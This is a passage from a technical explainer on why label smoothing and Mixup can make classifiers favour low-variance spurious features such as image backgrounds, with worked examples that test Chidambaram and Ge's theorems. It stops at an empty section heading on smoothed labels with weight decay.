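# How label smoothing and Mixup can favour low-variance spurious features

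## Shortcut learning, smoothed labels and mixed labels

Label smoothing and Mixup are methods for training classifiers, especially image classifiers. In ordinary training, the label on a photograph of a cow gives "cow" a probability of one and every other class zero. Both methods soften that label, so "cow" might get 0.91 and the other classes share the rest. This usually improves accuracy slightly, but it can also change which properties of an image the classifier relies on. Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, proved for linear models that softened labels favour whichever feature varies least among examples of the same class. This does no harm if that feature is the animal's shape, but if it is the meadow behind the animal, the classifier may fail on a cow at the beach.

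### What training minimises

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each possible class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, so a further step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities where they were.

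Training also needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which compares the predicted probabilities p with the label q, itself a list of probabilities:

loss = −(q_1 log p_1 + … + q_K log p_K)

An ordinary label has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

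Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, using their original inputs and labels. "Risk" means expected loss. It is "empirical" because the average is over the training examples rather than the full distribution that produced them, which is unknown.

Much of the theory concerns the simplest case, a linear model with two classes (+1 and −1). The model has a vector of weights w, one for each coordinate of the input x, and its logit is the weighted sum w·x. Multiplying the logit by the label y gives the margin, which is positive when the model is right and then grows with its confidence. Cross-entropy becomes log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and never reaches zero. If a weight vector gets every training example right, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further,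 so plain ERM has no finite solution.

Weight decay adds a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β sets the strength. Larger weights still lower the cross-entropy, but they raise the penalty at an increasing rate, and the minimum lies where the two effects balance. Weight decay is so routine that Chidambaram and Ge count it as part of standard training. When they compare softened labels with ordinary ones, the baseline is usually ERM with weight decay.

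### A classifier that relies on the background

A low training loss does not show which properties of the input a classifier uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small neural network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to sort them by location.

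The training images did not rule that out, because sorting by shape and sorting by location fit them equally well. Shape was the intended answer only because people expected it to be. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. It would have learned a different rule from the same data. So when several rules fit the data equally well, the training method and the model's design determine which one is learned.

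Location in this example is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but not in the data where the model is used. Shortcut learning means relying on a spurious feature when the intended signal was available. The move from the usual corners to new positions is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test or deployment data. Testing without such a shift does not reveal the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so accuracy looks fine until deployment. They also make the fair criticism that several research communities study this problem under different names and seldom cite each other.

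Backgrounds are the best-documented shortcut in real photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Then they cut the objects out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The new background came from an image of the same class in one test set, Mixed-Same, and from an image of a random class in another, Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves the same rough edges in both sets, so a gap in accuracy between them suggests that the model uses class information in the background.

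Models trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same. Models pretrained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points, and the team could not explain why they did better. Models trained only on backgrounds still classified around 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that changed the prediction to the background's class.

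The background is still informative as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones. A standard classifier got about 35% of the unmodified test images right only with the background's help. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on Mixed-Rand images instead, its accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background would have helped.

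The training recipe for the models that the team trained itself in this experiment lists weight decay, random crops, flips and colour changes, but no softening of labels. Classifiers can come to rely on the background without label smoothing or Mixup. An argument against those methods therefore has to show that they make a classifier rely on the background more than it otherwise would.

These results are from 2020, but newer models still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds ranked by how far the background's original class is from the object's class. Across 35 models, accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower on the most dissimilar pairings than on the most similar. CLIP, which learns from images together with text, followed the same trend. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still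 predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. The classes and the construction of the images differ from those used in 2020, so the results cannot show how much the problem has shrunk. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which introduces a method for training on images and text, still uses the older nine-class test to check whether its models depend on backgrounds.

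### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing because of the behaviour of cross-entropy described above. With an ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the true class's logit pulls away from the others, without end. They argued that this invites overfitting and leaves the model too confident to adapt. Their remedy moves a fraction α of the label's probability from the true class to an even spread over all K classes:

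- true class: 1 − α + α/K
- every other class: α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The true class loses only 0.09 because α is spread evenly over all ten classes, including the true one. With two classes and the same α, the labels are 0.95 and 0.05.

Smoothing changes the label only slightly but changes the loss substantially. Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the label. For the ten-class label, that happens when the true logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5. If training then widens the gap to 10, the ordinary loss falls from 0.09 to 0.0004, but the smoothed loss rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Label smoothing therefore penalises excessive confidence on every example, including those the model classifies correctly.

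Szegedy and colleagues also write the smoothed loss in an equivalent form, as (1 − α) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus α times the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The first term favours a high probability for the correct class, while the second favours equal probabilities for all classes.

In their ImageNet experiments, with α = 0.1, smoothing cut the error by about 0.2 percentage points, a modest gain from a method that adds almost no computation. Newer architectures can gain more. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that smoothing raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-Small, a compact vision transformer, from 74.21% to 75.91% in runs without Mixup.

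### Mixup

Mixup softens the label too, but it also changes the input. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed drawing two training examples at random and averaging them, labels included:

x_mix = λ·x_1 + (1 − λ)·x_2

y_mix = λ·y_1 + (1 − λ)·y_2

When Mixup combines a photograph of a cow with one of a horse at λ = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the cow picture and 100 in the horse picture gets brightness 170. The result looks like a double exposure in which the cow is more visible. Its label is 0.7 cow and 0.3 horse, and the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts exactly those probabilities. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) makes the general point that the Mixup loss has a lower bound above zero, and that a model with enough capacity is near the optimum only when its loss approaches that bound.

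Mixup draws each weight λ from a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(a, a), over the numbers between zero and one. (Mixup papers usually write α instead of a; the letter a distinguishes it from the smoothing fraction.) When a = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. When a is small, most draws are near zero or one, so most mixed images are close to one of the two originals, and Mixup approaches ERM as a approaches zero. When a is large, the draws cluster around one half. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that values of a between 0.1 and 0.4 improved on ERM, while large values led to underfitting.

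Mixup reduced ImageNet error more when training was longer. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it reduced the error from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes over the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, it reduced one network's error from 25.6% to 21.1%.

Mixup can also pair two images of the same class, which blends the images but leaves the label unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried mixing only such pairs and did not get the gains of ordinary Mixup. This suggests that the softened labels account for some of those gains, but it is not conclusive, because a blend of a cow and a horse is also a different kind of image from a blend of two cows.

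### Why practitioners keep using them

Practitioners use label smoothing and Mixup mainly to improve accuracy, but also to improve calibration. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. ERM tends to produce models that are more confident than their accuracy warrants. Chidambaram and Ge cite earlier studies in which label smoothing improved calibration and Mixup prevented some of the miscalibration that ERM causes.

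The benefit has limits, at least for smoothing. Chidambaram and Ge also cite work in which better calibration did not improve selective classification, where a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to part of the smoothed loss, which widens the gap between the true class's logit and the higher logits of wrong classes when the model's top choice is wrong. Smoothing can therefore make errors more confident.

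Both methods are still in use despite this, and current recipes often combine them. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) follows what it calls established practice for ImageNet. Every batch gets either Mixup, with a = 0.8, or CutMix, a related method that pastes a patch of one image into another, and label smoothing of 0.1 applies throughout. In a ten-class problem, Mixup and label smoothing together would turn the cow-and-horse label into 0.64 cow, 0.28 horse and 0.01 for each remaining class. *TreemapMix* (2026) uses Mixup as a baseline, also with a = 0.8. Small applied projects also use these methods. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) trained models to sort household and medical waste and applied Mixup or CutMix to a batch with a probability of one half.

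These recipes soften the labels of photographs in which the object and its background often predict the same class. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a classifier can reach the softened "cow" target by using the animal, the grass or a blend of the two. When two features both predict the training label, which one does a softened label favour?

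## What counts as a low-variance feature

According to Chidambaram and Ge, training with softened labels favours the feature that varies least within a class. "Varies" needs an exact definition because several other properties look like low variance but affect training differently.

### The definition

Take two classes in equal numbers, cows (+1) and horses (−1), and subtract from each feature its average over the whole training set. A feature that predicts the label then has a positive average in one class and an equally large negative average in the other. Multiplying each value x by its label y puts both classes on the same side of zero, and two numbers describe the result:

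μ = average of y·x

s = variance of y·x

A low-variance feature has a small within-class variance s and a nonzero average μ in the direction of its class. The condition on μ excludes features such as a pixel that is black in every photograph, which has s = 0 but is useless for classification.

The classes have to be balanced for this to work. If three quarters of the animals are cows, a feature that is always +1 for cows and −3 for horses averages zero. The product y·x is then 1 for cows and 3 for horses, so its variance is 0.75 even though the feature doesn't vary within either class. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge this in a footnote and add that they could use the variance of x within each class instead.

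Total variance is a different quantity because it ignores the labels. For balanced classes it equals μ² + s, so a feature can vary a lot across the dataset just because the classes are far apart.

With more than one feature, the covariances between features matter as well as their separate variances. Suppose that two background pixels have the value +1 in cow photographs and −1 in horse photographs, but the animal always covers one of the two and sets it to 0. For each pixel, y·x is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25. But the sum of y·x over both pixels is always 1, so its variance is zero. The covariance matrix of y·x, written Σ, contains the variance of each pixel and the covariance of each pair (here −0.25). The margins of a model with weights w have variance wᵀΣw, which is zero here if both weights are equal.

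A background colour can be a low-variance feature even though individual pixels change as the animal moves. Chidambaram and Ge point out that this happens in coloured MNIST, one of their test datasets. The sum of the background pixel values varies if the animals differ in size, but a corner pixel that no animal covers still has zero variance.

### The ratio μ²/s

The variance s depends on the units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies s by 10,000 without changing the information. Dividing μ² by s gives a unitless ratio that has a direct meaning for a classifier.

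Suppose a linear model uses only one feature and has to reach an average margin of m. It needs the weight m/μ, and its margins then have a variance of

(m/μ)²·s = m² / (μ²/s)

At a given average confidence, a higher ratio therefore means more equal margins, and label smoothing penalises unequal margins. Chidambaram and Ge state their theorems in terms of the variance alone because they consider the case where the variance shrinks to zero but μ does not. The ratio follows from a bound in their proof and can be used to compare features whose variance is not close to zero.

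The paper illustrates its theory with two coordinates. One is spread evenly between 1 and 10 for the positive class and between −1 and −10 for the negative class. The other is always 0.1 or −0.1. The table gives the numbers for both and for three invented variations.

| Feature (value of y·x) | μ | s | μ²/s | Correct sign | Smallest y·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 100% | 1 |
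| Always 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 100% | 0.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.00000675 | 4.5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Always 100 | 100 | 0 | infinite | 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 96% of cases, otherwise −1 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 96% | −1 |

### Magnitude, predictiveness and margin

A low-variance feature need not be small, though the two properties are easy to confuse because the constant coordinate in Chidambaram and Ge's example is also the small one. A feature that is always 100 also has no within-class variance. The feature spread between 0.001 and 0.01 has tiny values and a tiny s, but relative to its size it varies as much as the one spread between 1 and 10.

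A feature's predictiveness is how often its sign gives the right label. The feature spread between 1 and 10 is always right, but the one that is wrong in 4% of cases has a higher μ²/s. Predictiveness and this ratio are still related, because Cantelli's inequality limits the share of examples with the wrong sign to at most 1/(1 + μ²/s). A ratio of 99 therefore guarantees at least 99% accuracy, but a feature that is always right can still have a low ratio.

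A low-variance feature can have a small or a large margin. With a weight of 1, the spread-out coordinate gives every example a margin of at least 1, while the constant coordinate gives every example a margin of 0.1. A model therefore needs a weight of 10 on the constant coordinate to bring every margin up to 1, but only a weight of 1 on the spread-out coordinate. Weight decay penalizes the larger weight more, so it favours the coordinate with the higher variance. A feature that is always 100 needs a weight of only 0.01, so it has both low variance and a large margin.

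### Simplicity and availability

Many explanations of shortcut learning appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when complex ones would also work. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary that uses only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side and all negative ones on the other, and more if the classes alternate in several bands along the feature.

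The simplest feature in their synthetic data is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 for the positive class and between −0.1 and −1 for the negative class. This is Chidambaram and Ge's high-variance coordinate divided by ten, so its μ²/s is also 4.5. It is not a low-variance feature, even though it is as simple as this definition allows.

The reverse case is a feature that equals 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. No single threshold on this feature separates the classes, but its square is constant within each class, so a model that computes the square has a perfect low-variance feature. Variance therefore depends on which features are available to the model at a given stage, and a network's internal features can have low variance even when its raw inputs do not.

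Shah and colleagues found that networks can favour a simple feature over more predictive complex ones. They trained networks on data with one simple feature that was 95% predictive and many complex features that were each 100% predictive. The networks reached about 95% accuracy, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When the simple feature was absent from the data, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%. Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network can favour the simple feature even when relying on it gives much smaller margins.

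These results come from artificial data, where it is clear what the features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work on simplicity bias also relied on partly synthetic datasets, because it lacked a general definition of a feature.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a broader term, availability, for whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictiveness justifies. They increase it partly by multiplying the feature by a constant, which leaves μ²/s unchanged. In one experiment, the intended feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, which gives ratios of about 1.6 and 1.1 for their bell-shaped data. When the shortcut was 64 times larger in scale, the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and the extra reliance came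 from its scale alone.

Image backgrounds are probably available in this sense, because they cover many pixels. Hermann and colleagues showed an image classifier pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. A uniform background is both large and constant, so a classifier that relies on it may be responding to either property. An experiment meant to isolate variance has to hold the feature's size and strength fixed.

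Hermann and colleagues found little availability bias in linear models, and proved that there is none under simplifying assumptions. One assumption is that the within-class spread is very small, so the proof does not address whether models prefer low-variance or high-variance features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) include the spread in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They found that in linear networks trained with squared error, variation among similar examples gives more influence to features shared by most of the training data. When that variation is close to zero, a feature's influence no longer depends on how common it is.

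### Watermarks, snow and stop signs

An opaque watermark in a fixed place is close to an ideal low-variance feature if each class has its own watermark. If only the cow photographs have one, the same pixels still vary across the horse photographs, and s is half of that variance. A watermark that changes position is even less constant.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks of varying font, size and position to training photographs. Classifiers relied only weakly on the watermarks and much more on the natural backgrounds. The variation may be one reason, but a watermark also covers less of the image than a background does, and the comparison did not include a fixed watermark. The strong reliance on backgrounds is more informative. Natural backgrounds differ from one photograph to the next, so a feature does not need low pixel variance to become a shortcut.

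Whether snow counts as a low-variance feature depends on whether one measures pixels or learned features. The drifts, trees and shadows differ in every snowy photograph, so most pixels vary widely, although average brightness may vary less. However, a deep network can have an internal feature that responds to snow in general, and that feature could be almost constant across those photographs.

A low-variance feature can be the intended feature rather than a spurious one. Chidambaram and Ge give the example of a stop sign, which looks much the same everywhere while the street behind it changes.

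### Would normalising the inputs remove the effect?

Chidambaram and Ge anticipate the objection that if differences in variance cause the problem, one could normalise the inputs before training. Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation, the square root of its total variance. Whitening also removes the correlations between features, so that the total variance is the same in every direction.

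Multiplying a feature by a constant c turns μ into cμ and s into c²s, so μ²/s stays the same, but the weight the model needs changes from m/μ to m/(cμ). In the two-coordinate example, standardising divides the spread-out coordinate by about 6.1 and the constant one by 0.1. The weight needed to give every example a margin of at least one then rises from 1 to about 6.1 on the spread-out coordinate and falls from 10 to 1 on the constant one. As a result, weight decay favours the constant coordinate instead of the spread-out one.

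In *Counterbalancing Teacher*, Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022) derive the general version of this for models with more parameters than training examples. If training selects the smallest weights that fit the data, normalising the inputs shifts training towards features with low total variance. They also trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 3s after adding a red and a blue square to every 3. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales internal features during training, relied on the squares, while the same network without it made more use of the digits.

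Whitening has a similar effect. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that the max-margin solution on whitened data has the smallest average squared margin among solutions that give every example a margin of at least one. If a solution can give every example a margin of exactly one, it is the max-margin solution. In the two-coordinate example, only the constant coordinate can do this, so the model trained on whitened data ignores the other coordinate.

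Whitening does not change the optimal predictions of a linear model trained on softened labels without weight decay. It is a reversible change of coordinates, so the model can produce the same margins before and after, and the loss depends only on the margins. So when normalisation makes ordinary training and label smoothing agree, it does so by moving ordinary training towards the low-variance feature.

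A preference for low-variance features can still be useful, because the spurious feature does not always have low variance. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and found that it raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background where accuracy was lowest. In their synthetic data, the spurious feature was five times larger in scale than the intended one but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. Its μ²/s was about 1.7, against 100 for the intended feature, so a preference for the higher ratio favoured the intended feature.

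Chidambaram and Ge answer the objection by saying that their argument also applies to the features a network learns internally, which are harder to normalise. Those features change throughout training, and whitening them requires a good estimate of their covariance matrix. Holstege and colleagues worked with the fixed features of trained networks, and even there they had to adjust the estimate, because plain whitening can greatly magnify directions that carry little information. The reply is fair as a practical point, but Chidambaram and Ge concede too much, because normalising leaves label smoothing's preference in place even in a linear model, where it is easy to do.

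## Why label smoothing and weight decay can choose different features

Normalising the inputs does not remove label smoothing's preference for low-variance features, so the preference must come from the loss. Chidambaram and Ge explain it for a two-class linear model, where each example's loss depends only on its margin.

### A target for the margin

With two classes, the smoothed label gives the true class a probability of 1 − α/2 and the other class α/2. For an example with margin m, the smoothed loss is therefore

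(1 − α/2)·log(1 + exp(−m)) + (α/2)·log(1 + exp(m))

Since log(1 + exp(m)) equals m + log(1 + exp(−m)), this simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (α/2)·m

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. Smoothing adds the second term, a penalty proportional to the margin. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) similarly describes smoothing, for any number of classes, as approximately a linear penalty that pushes the logits towards equality.

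The ordinary term falls quickly while the margin is small and very slowly once it is large, but the penalty rises at the same rate throughout. Their sum is lowest at

m* = log((1 − α/2) / (α/2))

At α = 0.1 this is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The model then gives the true class a probability of 95%, matching the smoothed label.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
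| 1 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.257 |

Overshooting the target costs less than undershooting it by the same amount, but both cost something.

### Why spread around the target costs

Suppose two models both have an average margin of 2.94. The first gives every example that margin, while the second gives half the examples a margin of 1.94 and half a margin of 3.94. The average smoothed loss is 0.199 for the first model and 0.224 for the second.

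This is an instance of Jensen's inequality: if a loss curves upwards, its average over many margins is at least as high as its value at the average margin. Chidambaram and Ge also need to know how much higher. For that they use strong convexity, which means that the curvature (the second derivative) never falls below some positive number γ over the range of margins the model produces. Then

average loss ≥ loss at the average margin + (γ/2)·(variance of the margins)

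If the model gives the true class a probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). At the target it is

κ = (α/2)(1 − α/2)

which is 0.0475 for α = 0.1. The margins of the uneven model have a variance of 1, so the curvature at the target predicts an extra loss of about 0.024. The actual difference is 0.025.

Smoothing adds a linear term to the ordinary loss, so both losses have the same curvature at every margin, and curvature alone does not explain the preference. ERM can reduce the extra loss from unequal margins by making all the margins larger. At a margin of 10, the curvature is only 0.00005, so differences between examples hardly matter. Under smoothing, however, increasing the margins soon raises the loss. Once the average margin is near the target, the main way left to lower the loss is to bring the margins closer together.

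The proof must rule out infinite weights, because the curvature has no positive minimum over an unlimited range of margins. Chidambaram and Ge assume bounded inputs that vary in every direction. For any α above zero, the smoothed loss then grows without limit as the weights grow, so the weights that minimize it are finite and the margins stay within a finite range.

### What the smoothing theorem claims

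Chidambaram and Ge divide the input coordinates into a low-variance group L, such as the background, and a high-variance group H, such as the object. Their Assumption 3.5 has two parts:

- The average of y·x over the background coordinates is not zero, so the background carries some information about the class.
- The variance of y·x is above some positive number ρ in every direction within the object coordinates.

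Theorem 3.6 then says that, for any α strictly between 0 and 1, every weight vector that minimises the smoothed loss satisfies

‖w_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

Here w_H contains the weights on the object, and Σ_L is the covariance matrix of y·x for the background. The O means "at most a constant multiple of". If the background's variation shrinks to zero while its average stays fixed, the weight on the object should therefore shrink to zero too.

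The proof compares a model that uses only the background with one that also gives the object a noticeable weight. The background-only model can have an average margin exactly equal to the target, because the background's average is not zero. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible value only because the background varies a little, and this excess shrinks to zero as the variance does. In the other model, the margin also varies with the object, and that variation remains however constant the background is. Once the background is constant enough, the background-only model has the lower loss.

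Under this assumption, the model can favour the background even when the object could classify every example correctly. The theorem penalises the object's variation within a class and ignores how large a margin the object provides. It also leaves out weight decay, so a background that needs enormous weights is penalised no more than one that needs small weights. Theorem 3.7 states the same bound for Mixup.

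Both theorems are about the loss averaged over the full data distribution, not over a finite training set. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show when the difference matters. They study a broad class of losses that, like label smoothing, give each example a finite target. In one of their cases, a single feature is constant within each class and every other coordinate is noise. With more training examples than coordinates, the loss has only one minimiser, which uses the constant feature alone. With fewer examples than coordinates, other weight vectors also put every training example exactly on the target, so they all have the same loss. The constant feature was the true signal here, so relying on it gave perfect test accuracy.

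### What weight decay favours

For ordinary training with weight decay, Chidambaram and Ge need a different assumption. They assume that for every unit vector in the background coordinates, some unit vector in the object coordinates gives a larger margin on essentially every example (Assumption 3.2). The object therefore provides more margin for the same weight norm.

This assumption, which the paper calls strong, implies that the classes are linearly separable, although the paper says it does not. For any background direction u, the assumption supplies an object direction whose margin is always larger than u's. Applied to the opposite direction, −u, it supplies a second object direction whose margin is always larger than minus u's. The sum of the two object directions therefore has a margin that is always positive. This means the object coordinates alone separate the classes, so the result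 applies to fewer datasets than the paper suggests.

Theorem 3.3 says that under this assumption, the minimiser of the ordinary loss with any positive weight decay satisfies

‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖²

so at least half of the squared weight is on the object. The proof rests on moving weight from one group to the other. Suppose that a model has a weight of 3 along some background direction and a weight of 1 on the object. Take 0.1 away from the background and put it on the object direction that the assumption supplies. Every margin rises, because that direction always gives more margin than the background direction did. The sum of squares falls from 9 + 1 = 10 to at most 8.41 + 1.21 = 9.62. The new model has a lower cross-entropy and a lower penalty, so the old one was not the minimiser. The same move works whenever the background has more weight than the object.

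Corollary 3.4 extends the bound to the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least one. If the background had more weight than the object, the same move would keep all margins above one and make the vector smaller, which is impossible because it is already the smallest. The bound also applies to ERM without weight decay, because gradient descent on the ordinary loss gradually approaches the direction of the max-margin solution when the data are linearly separable, a known result that Chidambaram and Ge cite. This happens because once every margin m is large, the loss is close to the average of exp(−m), and the smallest margins contribute nearly all of it. Long training therefore concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, while label smoothing also pushes the largest margins down.

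With one background coordinate and one object coordinate, putting half of the squared weight on the object is enough to classify an example correctly even when its background is reversed, such as a cow on the kind of background that horses had in training. Assumption 3.2 then means that, on every training example, y·x for the object coordinate is larger than the absolute value of the background coordinate. If the object coordinate also has at least as much weight, it always contributes more to the model's output than the background does.

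That guarantee fails if the background is stronger at test time than in training. With equal weights, an object value of 1 cannot offset a reversed background value of 5. With many coordinates the bound is weaker still, because it limits the total weight on the object but not how the model divides it among the object's coordinates. Some coordinates may help on examples where others do not.

### One background and one object

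A small example, which is not from Chidambaram and Ge but satisfies both of their assumptions, shows the difference. The background has a mean of 0.1 with uniform noise of ±0.01, and the object has a mean of 2 with uniform noise of ±1. The two noises are independent.

| Feature (value of y·x) | μ | s | μ/s | μ²/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.0000333 | 3,000 | 300 |
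| Object, 1 to 3 | 2 | 0.333 | 6 | 12 |

Near the target, the smoothed loss is approximately a constant plus (κ/2)(m − m*)². The average of the squared distance from the target is the variance of the margins plus the squared gap between their average and the target:

w_L²·s_L + w_H²·s_H + (m* − average margin)²

At the minimum, a small change in either weight makes no difference to this sum. For each feature, that condition is

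w·s = (m* − average margin)·μ

The gap in brackets is the same for both features, so the weights are proportional to μ/s. Each feature contributes its weight times μ to the average margin, so its contribution is proportional to μ²/s. The object contributes 12 for every 300 from the background, or 4% as much.

Beck and colleagues prove the general version, in which the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, as in Fisher's linear discriminant. The result is exact for Gaussian data with any convex loss that has a single finite minimum, and for any data if the loss is exactly quadratic. Here it is an approximation, because the noise is uniform and the smoothed loss is only roughly quadratic.

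The resulting weights are about 28.2 on the background and 0.056 on the object. The average margin is 2.935, just below the target of 2.944. Beck and colleagues explain the shortfall as a compromise, because slightly smaller weights also reduce the spread.

Only the hardest example determines the max-margin solution. That example has a background value of 0.09 and an object value of 1. The smallest weights that give it a margin of one are 0.089 on the background and 0.992 on the object, which puts about 99% of the squared weight on the object.

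When the backgrounds are swapped at test time, so that every cow has the horses' background and every horse has the cows', the smoothed model misclassifies every example. Its margins lie between −3.05 and −2.37, and it gives the wrong class a probability above 90% each time. The max-margin model classifies every example correctly, with margins of at least 0.98.

If the background is absent at test time, with a value of zero, the smoothed model still gets every example right, with margins between 0.06 and 0.17 and probabilities of only 51 to 54%. Theorem 3.6 is about weights, not accuracy, and even a tiny weight on the object can be enough when the background doesn't oppose it. But any reversed background stronger than 0.006, which is 6% of its usual strength, makes every prediction wrong.

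Without weight decay, the smoothing strength α hardly affects how strongly the model prefers one feature over another, at least once training has converged. In the approximation, α changes the target and therefore the length of the weight vector, but not the ratio between the weights. Beck and colleagues checked this on simulated data with heavy-tailed noise, using a penalty on the squared logit in place of label smoothing. The direction of the weights changed abruptly when they introduced the penalty, then stayed nearly the same as they strengthened it.

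### How quickly the object's weight disappears

Theorem 3.6 says that the object's weight shrinks at least in proportion to the background's variance. The proof in the appendix does not establish that rate. It rests on two inequalities:

- The best background-only model exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times ‖Σ_L‖.
- A model whose object weight is larger than ε exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least a constant times ε².

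The minimiser cannot do worse than the background-only model, so ε² is at most a constant times ‖Σ_L‖, and ε is at most a constant times the square root of ‖Σ_L‖. If the background's variance falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the object's weight falls by a factor of 100 according to the stated theorem, but only by a factor of 10 according to the two inequalities.

The faster rate holds when the noise in the two features is independent, although the proof does not show it. In the example, reducing the background noise from ±0.01 to ±0.001 divides its variance by 100, and the object's weight falls from 0.056 to 0.0006.

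The faster rate fails if the noise is correlated. Suppose that one random quantity, such as the lighting, changes both features together, so that the background is 0.1 + 0.01ξ and the object is 2 + ξ, with ξ between −1 and 1. A model can then use the object to cancel the background's noise. With weights of 36.8 on the background and −0.368 on the object, ξ drops out and every example has a margin of exactly 2.94. No model can do better. If the background noise is ten times smaller, its variance falls by a factor of 100, but the best object weight shrinks only by a factor of about 12, to −0.030. With each further tenfold cut in the noise, the factor gets closer to 10, so the weight approaches the square-root rate.

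This case also exposes an error in the second inequality. It includes the object's variance but omits the object's covariance with the background, which can cancel that variance. The negative weight is also harmful because it lowers the probability the model gives the correct class as the object's value increases. If the background disappears, this model is wrong on every example, while the model trained on independent noise was right on all of them.

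The conclusion can fail when the background has more than one coordinate. Suppose one background coordinate is informative, with a mean of 0.1 and a little independent noise, and a second equals 0.01ξ. The second has a mean of zero and is a faint copy of the object's noise, like a shadow that grows with the animal. A weight of 1.47 on the object, −147 on the faint copy and zero on the informative coordinate again gives every example a margin of exactly 2.94. Making the copy ten times fainter changes its weight to −1,470 but leaves the object's weight at 1.47, so both background variances can shrink towards zero without reducing the object's weight.

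This example meets every condition in Assumption 3.5, so the theorem needs another. The proof treats the bound on the weights' size as fixed while the background's variance shrinks, but in this example the weights grow without bound. The theorem would hold if the background noise were independent of the object noise and the weights stayed bounded. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a watermark, but less so for a background whose visible part depends on the animal's size.

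### Smoothed labels with weight decay

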